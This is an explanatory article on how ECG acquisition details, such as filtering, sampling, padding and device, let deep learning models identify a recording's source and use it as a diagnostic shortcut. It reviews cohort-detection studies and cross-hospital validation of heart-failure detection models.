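# Recording devices and acquisition artifacts as shortcuts in deep learning models for electrocardiograms

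## How an ECG is recorded, and how the recording can reveal its source

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard hospital test lasts ten seconds, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and faults in how electrical signals travel through the heart. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained deep neural networks on ECGs. A deep neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values until the program's output matches the diagnoses attached to example recordings. Some of these networks detect conditions that doctors usually cannot see in an ECG, such as weak pumping by the heart's main chamber.

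Every recording comes from a hospital, study or machine (its recording source), and the source leaves marks on the signal that are unrelated to the patient's heart. If one source has more sick patients than another, a network can score well by recognising the source. The marks arise at ordinary technical steps between the skin and the stored file.

### What the twelve leads measure

Each heartbeat sends a wave of electrical change across the heart muscle, and the surrounding tissue conducts a weak version of it to the skin. On the trace, the P wave appears when the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, follows when the ventricles (the main pumping chambers) activate, and the T wave appears when they recover. The height of the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, helps doctors recognise a heart attack.

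A lead is one voltage trace, the difference in voltage between two points on the body. Ten electrodes yield twelve leads: four electrodes sit on the limbs, one of them only as an electrical reference, and six on the chest. The American standards statement by Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, gives the formulas. With RA, LA and LL for the voltages at the right arm, left arm and left leg, the limb leads are:

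- I = LA − RA
- II = LL − RA
- III = LL − LA = II − I
- aVR = −(I + II)/2
- aVL = I − II/2
- aVF = II − I/2

Leads I and II therefore determine the other four limb leads exactly. The chest leads, V1 to V6, each compare one chest electrode with the average of RA, LA and LL, and none can be calculated exactly from the others. Two limb leads and six chest leads thus give eight linearly independent signals. Kligfield and colleagues keep the four redundant leads because the extra viewing angles help human readers. The eight signals are still related because they all record the same heart. *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads* cites a figure that, in healthy people, three suitable combinations of the leads contain 98% of the information.

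### From the skin to the stored file

Electrode placement affects an ECG before the signal reaches any electronics. The V1 and V2 electrodes belong in the fourth gap between the ribs, but staff often place them one or two gaps too high. According to Kligfield and colleagues, each gap too high lowers the first upward deflection in those leads by about 0.1 millivolts, enough to imitate an old heart attack. Placing electrodes on the upper arm instead of the wrist also changes the voltages, and exercise laboratories move the limb electrodes to the torso. If a department's technicians share a placement habit, its recordings will show a consistent change in the height and shape of the waves.

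An amplifier then raises the small voltage at the skin, adding some noise, and a converter turns it into a series of numbers. Older converters take 1,000 to 2,000 readings per second and newer ones take 10,000 or more, mainly to catch the short pulses of pacemakers. The machine reduces the rate before storing the recording. This equipment affects how a pacemaker pulse looks in the file and how much fine noise surrounds the heartbeat.

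Filters then weaken chosen frequencies in the signal. The QRS complex has its main frequency near 10 hertz (cycles per second), and the T wave at 1 to 2 hertz. In adults, most of the diagnostic information lies below 100 hertz.

A high-pass filter removes slow drift, most of which comes from breathing. The American standard sets the filter's cutoff at 0.05 hertz. A cutoff of 0.5 hertz, once common in bedside monitors, gives a steadier baseline but can distort the ST segment to resemble a heart problem. Digital filters that process the signal both forward and backward avoid this distortion and may use a cutoff as high as 0.67 hertz. The remaining drift and the shape of the ST segment can therefore indicate how a recording was filtered.

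A low-pass filter removes fast noise such as muscle tremor. The recommended cutoff for adults rose from 100 hertz in 1975 to at least 150 hertz, and many machines also offer a 40-hertz setting for a cleaner trace. Lower cutoffs shrink the QRS complex, round off its notches, and leave almost no signal above the cutoff.

Mains electricity adds a hum at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in the United States, in the middle of the ECG's useful frequency range. A mains filter removes the hum but leaves a narrow gap at that frequency. Either the hum or the gap can reveal the country where the ECG was recorded.

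GE HealthCare's *A Guide to ECG Signal Filtering* advises clinicians to filter only when good patient preparation has failed to produce a clean trace. But machines sometimes apply mains, muscle and drift filters automatically. For this reason, the Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* notes that these filters may have been on for many of the 1,524 ECGs with faulty computer diagnoses that its task force gathered. Each manufacturer also typically has its own proprietary filtering (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025, *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*), so a hospital that buys from one manufacturer filters all its patients' ECGs the same way.

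The stored sampling rate limits the detail in an ECG because a digital signal can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. In practice, 500 readings per second support the 150-hertz cutoff. Amplitude resolution is the smallest voltage step in the file. A one-millivolt wave has 200 levels with 5-microvolt steps and 1,000 with 1-microvolt steps. Archives may also compress their files by a factor of eight or ten, which introduces an error of up to about 2%, mostly in the QRS complex, so the stored ECG can differ slightly from the one printed at the bedside.

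Most networks expect an input of fixed size, so researchers fill short recordings with zeros. *Association between electrocardiographic age and cognitive function* used ten-second ECGs from UK Biobank, a large British volunteer study, resampled them to 400 readings per second, and padded the resulting 4,000 readings per lead to 4,096 with 96 zeros. A seven-second recording would need 1,296 zeros. In a collection that mixes studies, the flat stretch at the end reveals a recording's original length, and often which study it came from.

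Exporting the file adds the last clues to its source. Most systems list the limb leads in the historical order I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, while the Cabrera order is aVL, I, −aVR, II, aVF, III, with aVR inverted. Units also differ. *ECG-LLM* (2026), a model trained on four collections, required converting one of them, EchoNext, back to millivolts because its publishers had rescaled each lead separately. After this rescaling, lead III no longer equals lead II minus lead I, so simple arithmetic on the three values is enough to recognise the file.

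### Which traces survive standardisation

Before training on mixed data, researchers usually resample all ECGs to one rate and normalise each lead (subtract its average and divide by its typical size). Resampling changes the spacing of the readings and removes frequencies above half the new rate. Normalisation shifts and scales each lead as a whole, and neither step can restore signal that a filter has removed.

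| Step | Trace | After resampling | After normalising each lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode placement | Height and shape of waves | Stays | Shape stays, overall height goes |
| Amplifier | Fine noise | Stays below half the new rate | Stays, relative to the heartbeat |
| High-pass filter | Drift, form of the ST segment | Stays | Stays |
| Low-pass filter | Missing fine detail | Stays, unless the new rate cuts lower still | Stays |
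| Mains | Hum or gap at 50 or 60 hertz | Stays at 500 readings per second, largely goes at 100 | Stays |
| Sampling rate | Number of readings, ceiling on detail | Number evens out, a low ceiling stays | Stays |
| Amplitude resolution | Size of voltage steps | Steps blur | Number of steps stays |
| Compression | Small errors in the QRS complex | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Length and padding | Flat stretch at the end | Stays | Stays |
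| Lead order | Sequence and sign of leads | Stays | Stays |
| Units | Overall scale | Stays | Goes |

Resampling can also add a clue to a recording's source. At 100 readings per second, a recording can only represent frequencies below 50 hertz, so 60-hertz power-line hum appears as a false 40-hertz wave unless the software filters it out first.

Evidence from dermatology suggests that data converted to a uniform format can still reveal its source. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) examined 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, all resized and cropped to the same resolution. A network could still infer the pictures' original height, with a detectability score of 0.89, compared with 0.11 for the patient's age. They treat the original size as a proxy for the camera or clinic.

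Filtering also affects how physicians read ECGs. In *Inappropriate surface ECG signal filtering significantly reduces physicians' ability*, Zhao, Smisek and Curila (2026) studied left bundle branch block, a fault in the conduction path to the left ventricle. One strict definition of it depends on small notches and slurs in the QRS complex. They took ECGs from 53 candidates for a pacemaker that resynchronises the ventricles, and produced an unfiltered version and three filtered ones. The unfiltered recordings contained 196 notches and slurs. A filter that passed only 0.05 to 25 hertz left 153, turned 48% of the notches into slurs and erased 38% of the slurs. With that filter, three physicians and a computer algorithm missed between a third and a half of the cases.

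A cutoff of 25 hertz is well below the 40 hertz that Kligfield and colleagues already reject for measuring amplitudes. The physicians did about as well with a 60-hertz cutoff as on unfiltered ECGs, but the algorithm needed a cutoff of 150 hertz. A difference in filters between two hospitals can therefore make a program less accurate even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because heavier filtering removes signs of the disease from the signal.

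### Two conditions for a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) gives an example from cardiology. Atrial fibrillation appears on an ECG as irregular beats without P waves. If many of the training examples happen to have a heart rate near 88 beats per minute, a network may treat that rate as the sign of the disease and miss patients whose hearts beat faster or slower.

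A network can learn a shortcut only if it can detect a cue in the signal and that cue is associated with the label (here, the diagnosis) in the training data. Drenkow and colleagues measure these two conditions separately. In their photographs, skin colour was moderately detectable but had no measurable association with malignancy, so it would not have helped a network predict malignancy. Original image height was both detectable and associated with malignancy. In ECGs, the cue can be any of the traces in the table, and the association arises whenever hospitals differ in the share of their patients who have the disease, which they nearly always do.

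A model can identify many diseased patients just by recognizing which hospital recorded the ECG. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 ECGs, with 30% from patients with the disease at A and 5% at B. If the model gives every ECG from A a high score and every ECG from B a low one, it flags 300 of the 350 diseased patients, a true positive rate of 0.857. It also flags 700 of the 1,650 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 0.424.

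The usual summary of such performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two hospitals yield 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs:

- in 285,000 pairs the diseased patient is in A and the healthy one in B, and the model ranks them correctly;
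- in 35,000 it is the other way round, and the model is wrong;
- in 257,500 both patients are in the same hospital and tie.

The AUROC is (285,000 + 128,750)/577,500, or about 0.72. A developer could take that for a modest but real ability to diagnose.

Within hospital A or hospital B alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. At a third hospital, the score depends only on whether the equipment resembles A's or B's, so the AUROC is again 0.5 unless equipment and disease are associated there too. An internal test, on new patients from the training hospitals, gives 0.72 again and so doesn't reveal the failure. Testing on patients from a source absent from training, called an external test, does reveal it. If the disease had been equally common at both hospitals, at 17.5%, the model would have scored 0.5 from the start, however well it recognised the hospitals.

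Real networks combine information about the source with signs of disease. The odds of disease are 0.30/0.70 in A and 0.05/0.95 in B, a ratio of 8.1. Even a network that detects signs of disease well can lower its training error by raising its predicted odds about eightfold for any ECG with traces of A. Patients with identical hearts then receive very different scores at A and B. This adjustment is statistically sound as long as the network serves only A and B, because patients at A are more likely to be ill. It becomes an error when the network is used elsewhere, or when A buys B's machines.

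Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, build their account of shortcuts on this point. Ordinary training adjusts a model's scores to each group's own rate of disease, so they rescale the scores to a common rate. For a score r in a group with disease rate π, and a chosen common rate π*, the new score is

r′ = (π*/π)·r / [(π*/π)·r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))·(1 − r)].

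If r is the hospital's own rate, as in a well-calibrated model that predicts from the hospital alone, r′ equals π* for everybody and the AUROC drops to 0.5, because the correction keeps only what the model predicts from real signs of disease.

Kina and Petersen tested the idea on chest X-rays, where drains, a treatment for collapsed lung, can serve as a shortcut to that diagnosis. One network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on images where drains and disease went together and 0.23 where that relationship was reversed. Calibrating each group separately to a common rate brought both to 0.73. The network had evidently learned genuine signs of the disease, but its final step had overridden them. The test set held only 100 images, though the gap between 0.23 and 0.73 is large. The method also requires knowing each patient's group at the time of use.

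### Decodability, reliance and harm

Their result depends on a two-part structure that most current networks share. An encoder turns the ECG into a list of numbers, the embedding, and a small final part, the head, turns the embedding into a diagnosis. A foundation model is an encoder pretrained on a very large collection for reuse in many tasks, often by freezing the encoder and training only a new head. Pretraining does not remove the problem. Kina and Petersen argue that if the embedding contains information about the source, and the source is correlated with the diagnosis, nothing in training keeps the new head from using it.

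Studies often measure whether a recording's source can be decoded rather than whether the diagnostic head relies on it. Decodability is how well the source can be predicted from a signal or an embedding, and researchers measure it by training a small extra classifier, called a probe. Reliance is the degree to which the diagnostic output depends on source cues. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because a head can ignore information that a probe easily recovers. The paper tests reliance by changing the information the head could rely on and observing whether its decisions change.

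Showing that this reliance causes harm, by lowering accuracy at another hospital, requires still more evidence, since accuracy can fall for many reasons. Patients may be older or less ill, doctors may apply a diagnosis differently, and a change of sampling rate or leads may lower accuracy by itself. van de Leur, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022), in *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning*, trained a network on data from five Dutch hospitals and saw its AUROC fall from 0.86 on the development data to 0.77 at two others. They attributed the drop to overfitting, given the network's many parameters. They thought the make of ECG machine mattered little, because the network also did well at an external hospital that used a different brand. The two external hospitals had only 57 deaths between them, so this is weak evidence that the machines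 mattered little, but the drop is no better evidence that the network relied on a shortcut.

Accuracy can also hold up across equipment. Karabayir and Akbilgic, who argue that ECG models generalise well, describe a network that predicts heart failure within ten years. It scored 0.76 on held-out patients from its training study, whose ECGs all came from a GE system, and 0.77 at a hospital in Memphis that used another company's system. With only one vendor in the training data, the vendor could not correlate with the diagnosis, so learning to tell vendors apart would not have helped the network. Collections that mix machines are harder, because there the vendor can correlate with the diagnosis.

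PTB-XL, an open German collection used in many of these experiments, holds 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 hospital patients, according to *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025). Its records name the recording device, but Mussabayeva and colleagues caution that the device is also associated with the recording period, the clinic's workflow and the mix of patients.

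## Networks that can tell which study an ECG came from

Researchers test how well a network can detect a recording's source by training it to predict the source instead of the diagnosis. In 2026, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff did this with 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from five cohorts, each made up of the participants in one study. Four were Danish and the fifth was the UK Biobank.

The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along the signal, to identify the cohort each ECG came from. They evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the recordings into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Every cohort has to appear in the training data, whereas the multi-source scheme in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) holds back a whole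 source. The network identified the correct cohort for 93.4% of the ECGs, with an F1 score of 77.1%.

### Why the two scores differ

Accuracy is the share of all ECGs that the network assigns correctly, so a large cohort counts for more than a small one. The F1 score starts from each cohort separately. Let TP be the number of ECGs that the network correctly assigns to a cohort, FP the number it wrongly assigns there, and FN the number of that cohort's ECGs that it assigns elsewhere. Then

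F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

Averaging these values over the cohorts gives each cohort the same weight, whatever its size. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues report F1 because unequal sample sizes affect it less, which is consistent with this kind of average.

Suppose a collection holds 9,000 ECGs from one cohort and 1,000 from another, and a network correctly recognises 8,800 from the large cohort and 500 from the small one. Its accuracy is 93%. Its F1 score is 0.96 for the large cohort and 0.59 for the small one, which average to 0.775. The accuracy and average F1 score in this invented example are close to the reported pair, even though the network recognises only half of the small cohort.

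The actual network assigned about 4,600 ECGs to the wrong cohort. In a collection this large, misclassifying every recording from a cohort of 1,000 people would lower accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but could lower the average F1 by up to 20 points. The lower F1 therefore suggests that the network often confused some of the smaller cohorts. The network still did far better than guessing, since always naming the largest of five cohorts could not give an average F1 above 20%.

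Breast X-rays give a similar result. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) preprocessed three collections identically and could still tell them apart almost perfectly. To account for unequal sizes, they reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class.

### Why diabetes produced bias and sex did not

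Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues also tested when a network's ability to recognise the cohort biases its other predictions. They chose two outcomes, sex, which is easy to predict from an ECG, and diabetes, which is hard. For each, they compared an equal distribution across cohorts with a skewed one. They found bias only for diabetes, the harder outcome, and only when its distribution was skewed.

A computer can easily identify a person's sex from an ECG, which cardiologists can hardly do. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 8,939 ECGs from one Danish population study and tested it on 6,667 from another. The network identified sex with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. Most of the information about sex was in the QRS complex, and blanking that part of the heartbeat cut accuracy to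 62%.

Diabetes shows up less clearly in an ECG. In UK Biobank participants without diagnosed heart disease, *Multi-modal characterisation of early-stage, subclinical cardiac deterioration* links type 2 diabetes to a faster resting heart rate, lower T waves and a longer QTc interval (the time the ventricles take to activate and recover, corrected for heart rate). These are average differences between groups, and many other things change a person's heart rate or T waves.

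As in the earlier example of hospitals A and B, knowing an ECG's source does not help a network detect a disease that is equally common everywhere. The same example, with its original rates of 30% and 5%, can be used to calculate the effect of difficulty. The calculation assumes that a network recognises the hospital perfectly and combines this optimally with the signs in the heartbeat. It also assumes that the strength of those signs follows two bell curves of equal width, one for diseased and one for healthy patients.

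- If the heartbeat alone gives an AUROC of 0.96, as for sex, adding the hospital raises it to 0.97.
- If the heartbeat alone gives 0.65, adding the hospital raises it to 0.78.

In a typical patient, the strong signs change the odds of disease about 21-fold, which usually outweighs the hospital's eightfold effect. The weak signs change the odds only 1.2-fold. At a third hospital, where the source no longer helps, performance drops by 0.01 on the easy task and 0.13 on the hard one. The absence of bias for sex may therefore mean that the effect was too small to measure. A person with an ambiguous ECG could still get a different answer depending on the cohort.

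The way networks learn may widen this gap. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes artificial tasks in which a misleading feature was easier to learn than the valid one. A network of fixed size relied more on the misleading feature as the task became more complex. When the task was simple, even a strong association between the two features did not make the network rely on the misleading one. Larger networks were more robust at any given level of complexity.

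Some cohorts are skewed by design because they recruit by disease. The Danish Thousand & 2 study has 1,030 participants, all with type 2 diabetes, according to *Epicardial adipose tissue predicts incident cardiovascular disease and mortality*. Adding such a cohort to a general population study provides many more diabetic patients, but it also lets a network predict diabetes perfectly in those recordings from their source alone.

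Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tried this kind of addition with mammograms. Their Canadian screening collection had only 149 suspicious cases among 5,997, so they added abnormal cases from two other collections that contained no normal screening exams. The AUROC on Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. This could happen if the network learned to treat the look of the added collections as a sign of abnormality. But the added cases also looked different from Canadian cancers, and that alone could have made them poor training material.

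### A cue that nobody has identified

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not explain how their network recognised the cohorts. They considered the ECG device, its software, and the participants' sex, age and other illnesses, but could not attribute the performance to any of them.

This counts against the simplest explanations, such as that the network merely distinguishes two makes of machine or older people from younger ones. Researchers also cannot assume that matching participants for age and sex, or choosing studies with the same equipment, will hide the cohort. But device and age may still contribute, since several weak differences could together identify a cohort even if none could alone.

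The cue may also be something the studies never recorded, such as a habit of electrode placement or a changed filter setting. Participants in different studies may also differ in body build or ancestry. The network would then be partly detecting differences between the participants, which correcting for equipment effects would not remove, and it could still use those differences as a shortcut when predicting diabetes.

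Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell which department of New York's Mount Sinai Hospital had taken a portable chest X-ray. It was right for all 6,254 test images. The team found the cause only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could have used these image differences to predict pneumonia.

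### Checking a result with a cohort-only baseline

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend that researchers who suspect confounding train a baseline model solely to tell the cohorts apart, then use it to assess how strong the confounding is. Researchers can do this without knowing which cue distinguishes the cohorts.

To compare the baseline with a diagnostic model, one can turn its output into a disease score. For an ECG x, let P(c|x) be the baseline's probability that x comes from cohort c, and let π_c be the share of people in that cohort who have the disease. The score is

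s(x) = Σ P(c|x)·π_c,

summed over all cohorts. A person whose ECG looks 80% like a cohort with a disease rate of 30%, and 20% like one with a rate of 5%, gets a score of 0.25. The AUROC of this score shows how well the cohort alone predicts the disease.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that knowing the cohort does not help predict the diagnosis, however accurately the baseline identifies the cohort. If the AUROC is close to that of the diagnostic model, the model could have achieved most of its performance by recognising cohorts. A developer should then test the model within each cohort separately, where differences between cohorts cannot help it.

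Zech and colleagues had already made a similar comparison with X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861, while a network trained on both collections reached 0.931. The ranking used the true hospital instead of a predicted one, but this matters little because another of their networks recognised both sources more than 99.9% of the time.

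The network had learned real signs of pneumonia, but the pooled score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it could detect them. Tested within one hospital at a time, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. At a third institution, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The small difference between 0.931 and 0.861 therefore doesn't mean that the network had almost no diagnostic skill.

The baseline can also overstate the problem. If everyone in a cohort has diabetes, a model may recognise the cohort partly by recognising diabetes, and its score then includes genuine signs of the disease. Training the baseline only on people without diabetes would avoid this, but a cohort like Thousand & 2 has no such people. A high baseline score also does not prove that the diagnostic model uses the cohort. Mussabayeva and colleagues express the same reservation about identifying the recording device from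 a foundation model's embeddings.

### Three public collections compared

Differences between sources can be seen even without training a network to find them. *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models* (Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2023) compared the three largest freely available collections of clinical ten-second ECGs on PhysioNet. The PTB-XL recordings came from Schiller machines from 1989 to 1996. The Chapman collection, with 45,152 patients, came from General Electric machines. The Georgia collection has 10,344 patients from the southeastern United States, and its equipment is unknown.

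All three collections contain twelve-lead ECGs sampled 500 times per second. To remove differences in units, the team divided each ECG by its largest absolute value. They then took 150 ECGs with atrial fibrillation and 150 with a normal rhythm from each collection, matching the groups for age and sex.

An algorithm described the frequencies in short stretches of each signal as "words" and counted them. A second algorithm placed ECGs with similar counts close together on a two-dimensional map. Neither step used the diagnosis or the source. Within each collection, atrial fibrillation separated well from normal rhythm, most cleanly in Georgia. On a map of all three collections, the two rhythms were still partly separated, but the ECGs also grouped by source. Plagwitz and colleagues conclude that differences between sources could completely hide a disease that affects the signal less than atrial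 fibrillation does.

They also trained two types of convolutional network on one collection at a time, and tested them on that collection and on the other two. The four tasks were identifying sex, age over 50, atrial fibrillation, and first-degree block (delayed conduction from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart). In every case, the networks performed worse on the collections they had not been trained on.

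| Task | ECGs used per collection | Average loss of balanced accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1,493 | 0.08 |
| Age over 50 | 1,500 | 0.05 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,268 | 0.04 |
| First-degree block | 956 | 0.04 |

For age, balanced accuracy went from 0.70 to 0.65, and for atrial fibrillation from 0.80 to 0.76.

Each network was trained on only one source, so these losses are not evidence that it used the source as a shortcut. Differences in filtering or diagnostic habits could explain them, and matching for age and sex corrects for neither. Sex prediction had the largest loss in this experiment but showed no cohort bias in the Danish and British data, which suggests that a task can transfer poorly between sources even when networks don't use the source as a clue.

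### Changing only the association

Cohorts differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing all the training sets from the same pool of patients and changing only how strongly the source correlates with the disease.

Zech and colleagues tested how differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals affect a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied the rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the external AUC fell to 0.641. The external scores are imprecise because the Indiana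 collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between the internal and external scores in the skewed set is far larger than that uncertainty.

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to individual machines. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The four scanners examined were the same model but differed in noise, laser energy and defective sensors. Matching studies by the make and model of their equipment may therefore not remove differences between individual machines.

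The main experiment used calf images from two of the scanners, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The team first tried to remove the scanners' traces with five corrections, such as replacing the signals of broken sensors and averaging out noise. A network could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0, and with 0.98 from patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. The AUROC for recognising the disease was much lower, at about 0.77.

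They then built nine training sets of 96 people. Each had 48 healthy and 48 diseased people, with 48 people from each scanner, and only the pairing of scanner and disease changed. They measured the pairing by the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when scanner and disease are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the scanner determines the disease completely. With these group sizes,

φ = a/24 − 1,

where a is the number of diseased people imaged on scanner 1. At φ = 0.25, 30 of the 48 diseased people come from scanner 1 and 18 from scanner 2, an imbalance that could easily arise in a real study.

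The test set held 64 people, 16 for each combination of scanner and health. Networks trained with no association between scanner and health (φ = 0) performed about equally well on both scanners. Bias appeared at a φ of 0.25 in either direction and grew with the association. At φ = 1 and φ = −1, the networks classified everyone by scanner alone. A network trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger association, but its AUROC fell steadily as the association weakened and then reversed. Heat maps showed that the image regions influencing the decision shifted from the tissue to areas of scanner noise, including some above the skin.

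The patients came from one pool and the group sizes stayed fixed, so the association itself must have caused the change. The ECG cohorts cannot show this as directly, because their patients, equipment and procedures all differ together. The experiment by Bender and colleagues was limited to two versions of one scanner model, one disease and a small test set. They attribute the strong effect partly to the scanner being easy to recognise while the diagnosis was difficult, but they did not vary the difficulty, so the comparison of sex and diabetes remains the more direct evidence on that point.

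With the association removed (φ = 0), the network's early and middle layers still contained clear information about which scanner had made the image, although this information had little apparent effect on the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues warn that it could become a problem again if someone reuses the network's encoder for another task.

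## Heart-failure models trained at one hospital and tested at others

Outside controlled experiments, developers usually notice a problem only when a model is used at a new hospital and its accuracy falls. Researchers have studied this closely for left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), a weakness in the pumping of the heart's main chamber that can lead to heart failure. Doctors diagnose LVSD when the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out, is below 35% or 40%. They usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. An ECG is cheaper and easier to obtain, so a network that detects LVSD from an ECG could show which patients need the scan.

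### A fall in accuracy in Russia

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, built such a network from the ECGs and echocardiograms of 44,959 patients. On other Mayo patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.93. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 4,277 adults from the general population of two Russian cities, where the AUROC was 0.82. With the cut-off chosen at Mayo, the network found 7 of the 26 people with LVSD (27%), compared with 86% of cases at Mayo.

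The Russian study differed from the Mayo data in several ways. It used Hungarian ECG machines with different filtering. Its participants were younger and healthier than the Mayo patients, and only 0.6% of them had LVSD, against 7.8% at Mayo. The diagnosis was also less certain, because two standard ways of calculating the ejection fraction agreed poorly. Attia and colleagues could not tell whether the signal processing or the ultrasound measurements had caused the drop, although they checked the calculation method and the length of the ECGs and found little effect from either.

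With 26 cases, the AUROC is also imprecise (95% interval 0.75 to 0.90). Part of the failure came from the cut-off alone. Lowering it from 0.256 to 0.016 raised the share of cases found to 85%, but the model then flagged 36% of all participants.

### Four hospitals and one architecture

That unexpected drop led Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022), in *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, to train new models at several hospitals and compare them. They gathered 221,846 ECGs, each taken within 14 days of an echocardiogram, from patients aged 20 or over:

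- 75,033 from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston;
- 79,663 from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston;
- 36,314 from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF);
- 30,836 from Keio University Hospital in Japan.

They trained one network per hospital to detect an ejection fraction below 40%. All four had the same architecture: a convolutional layer, twenty layers of a larger convolutional module, and a final layer that combines the results. The published code, obi-ml-public's *ECG-LV-Dysfunction*, takes ten-second, twelve-lead recordings at 250 readings per second, in millivolts, so the networks were not directly exposed to differences in stored sampling rate or units.

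At each hospital, half of the data went to training, a fifth to choosing the best version of the network, and the remaining 30% to the internal test. No patient appeared in more than one part. Training used every available ECG. For testing, the team kept only one ECG per patient, the one closest in time to the echocardiogram, so that patients with many recordings would not inflate the score. Each network then faced the patients of the other three hospitals. (Leave-source-out testing does the reverse, training on several hospitals and testing on one.)

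The networks from Brigham and Keio show why the external test matters. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Tested at | Trained at Brigham | Trained at Keio |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham | 0.913 (internal) | 0.856 |
| Massachusetts General | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| UCSF | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| Keio | 0.915 | 0.914 (internal) |

The Brigham and Keio networks performed equally well on patients from their own hospitals. At other hospitals, the Brigham network's performance barely dropped, while the Keio network's fell by between 0.037 and 0.065. The Brigham network also matched the Keio network on Keio's patients.

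Yagi and colleagues also set both networks to find 80% of LVSD cases and counted how many of the flagged patients had the condition. At Massachusetts General, 41% of the patients flagged by the Brigham network had LVSD, compared with 27% for the Keio network; at UCSF, the shares were 33% and 26%. At Massachusetts General, this works out to 1.4 false alarms per case found for the Brigham network and 2.7 for the Keio network. A hospital that chose between the networks by their internal scores could therefore order almost twice as many unnecessary scans as it would have with the other network.

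### What could explain the gap

At Massachusetts General and UCSF, both networks were tested on the same patients and against the same ultrasound measurements. Hard-to-classify patients or inaccurate scans would have lowered both networks' accuracy, so the difference between their results must come mainly from what each learned from its training hospital's data.

The most obvious possible explanation is sample size. Half of the Brigham collection is about 37,500 ECGs, while half of the Keio collection is about 15,400. A network trained on fewer examples tends to learn patterns that transfer less well, but it may still score well internally if the local patients are easier to classify. Retraining the Brigham network on a random sample of 15,400 Brigham ECGs would have tested this explanation, but Yagi and colleagues do not report doing so.

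The Brigham network was about equally accurate across age, sex and race, but less accurate in patients with certain ECG abnormalities. Its AUROC was 0.856 in atrial fibrillation, 0.859 in paced rhythms and 0.791 in left bundle branch block. Other LVSD models have the same weakness. König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, tested an existing model at the Heart Center Leipzig and found an AUROC of 0.878 overall but 0.815 in atrial fibrillation. A model will therefore score lower at a hospital with many such patients. This doesn't explain the gap between Brigham and Keio, though, because all four networks were less accurate in similar groups of patients.

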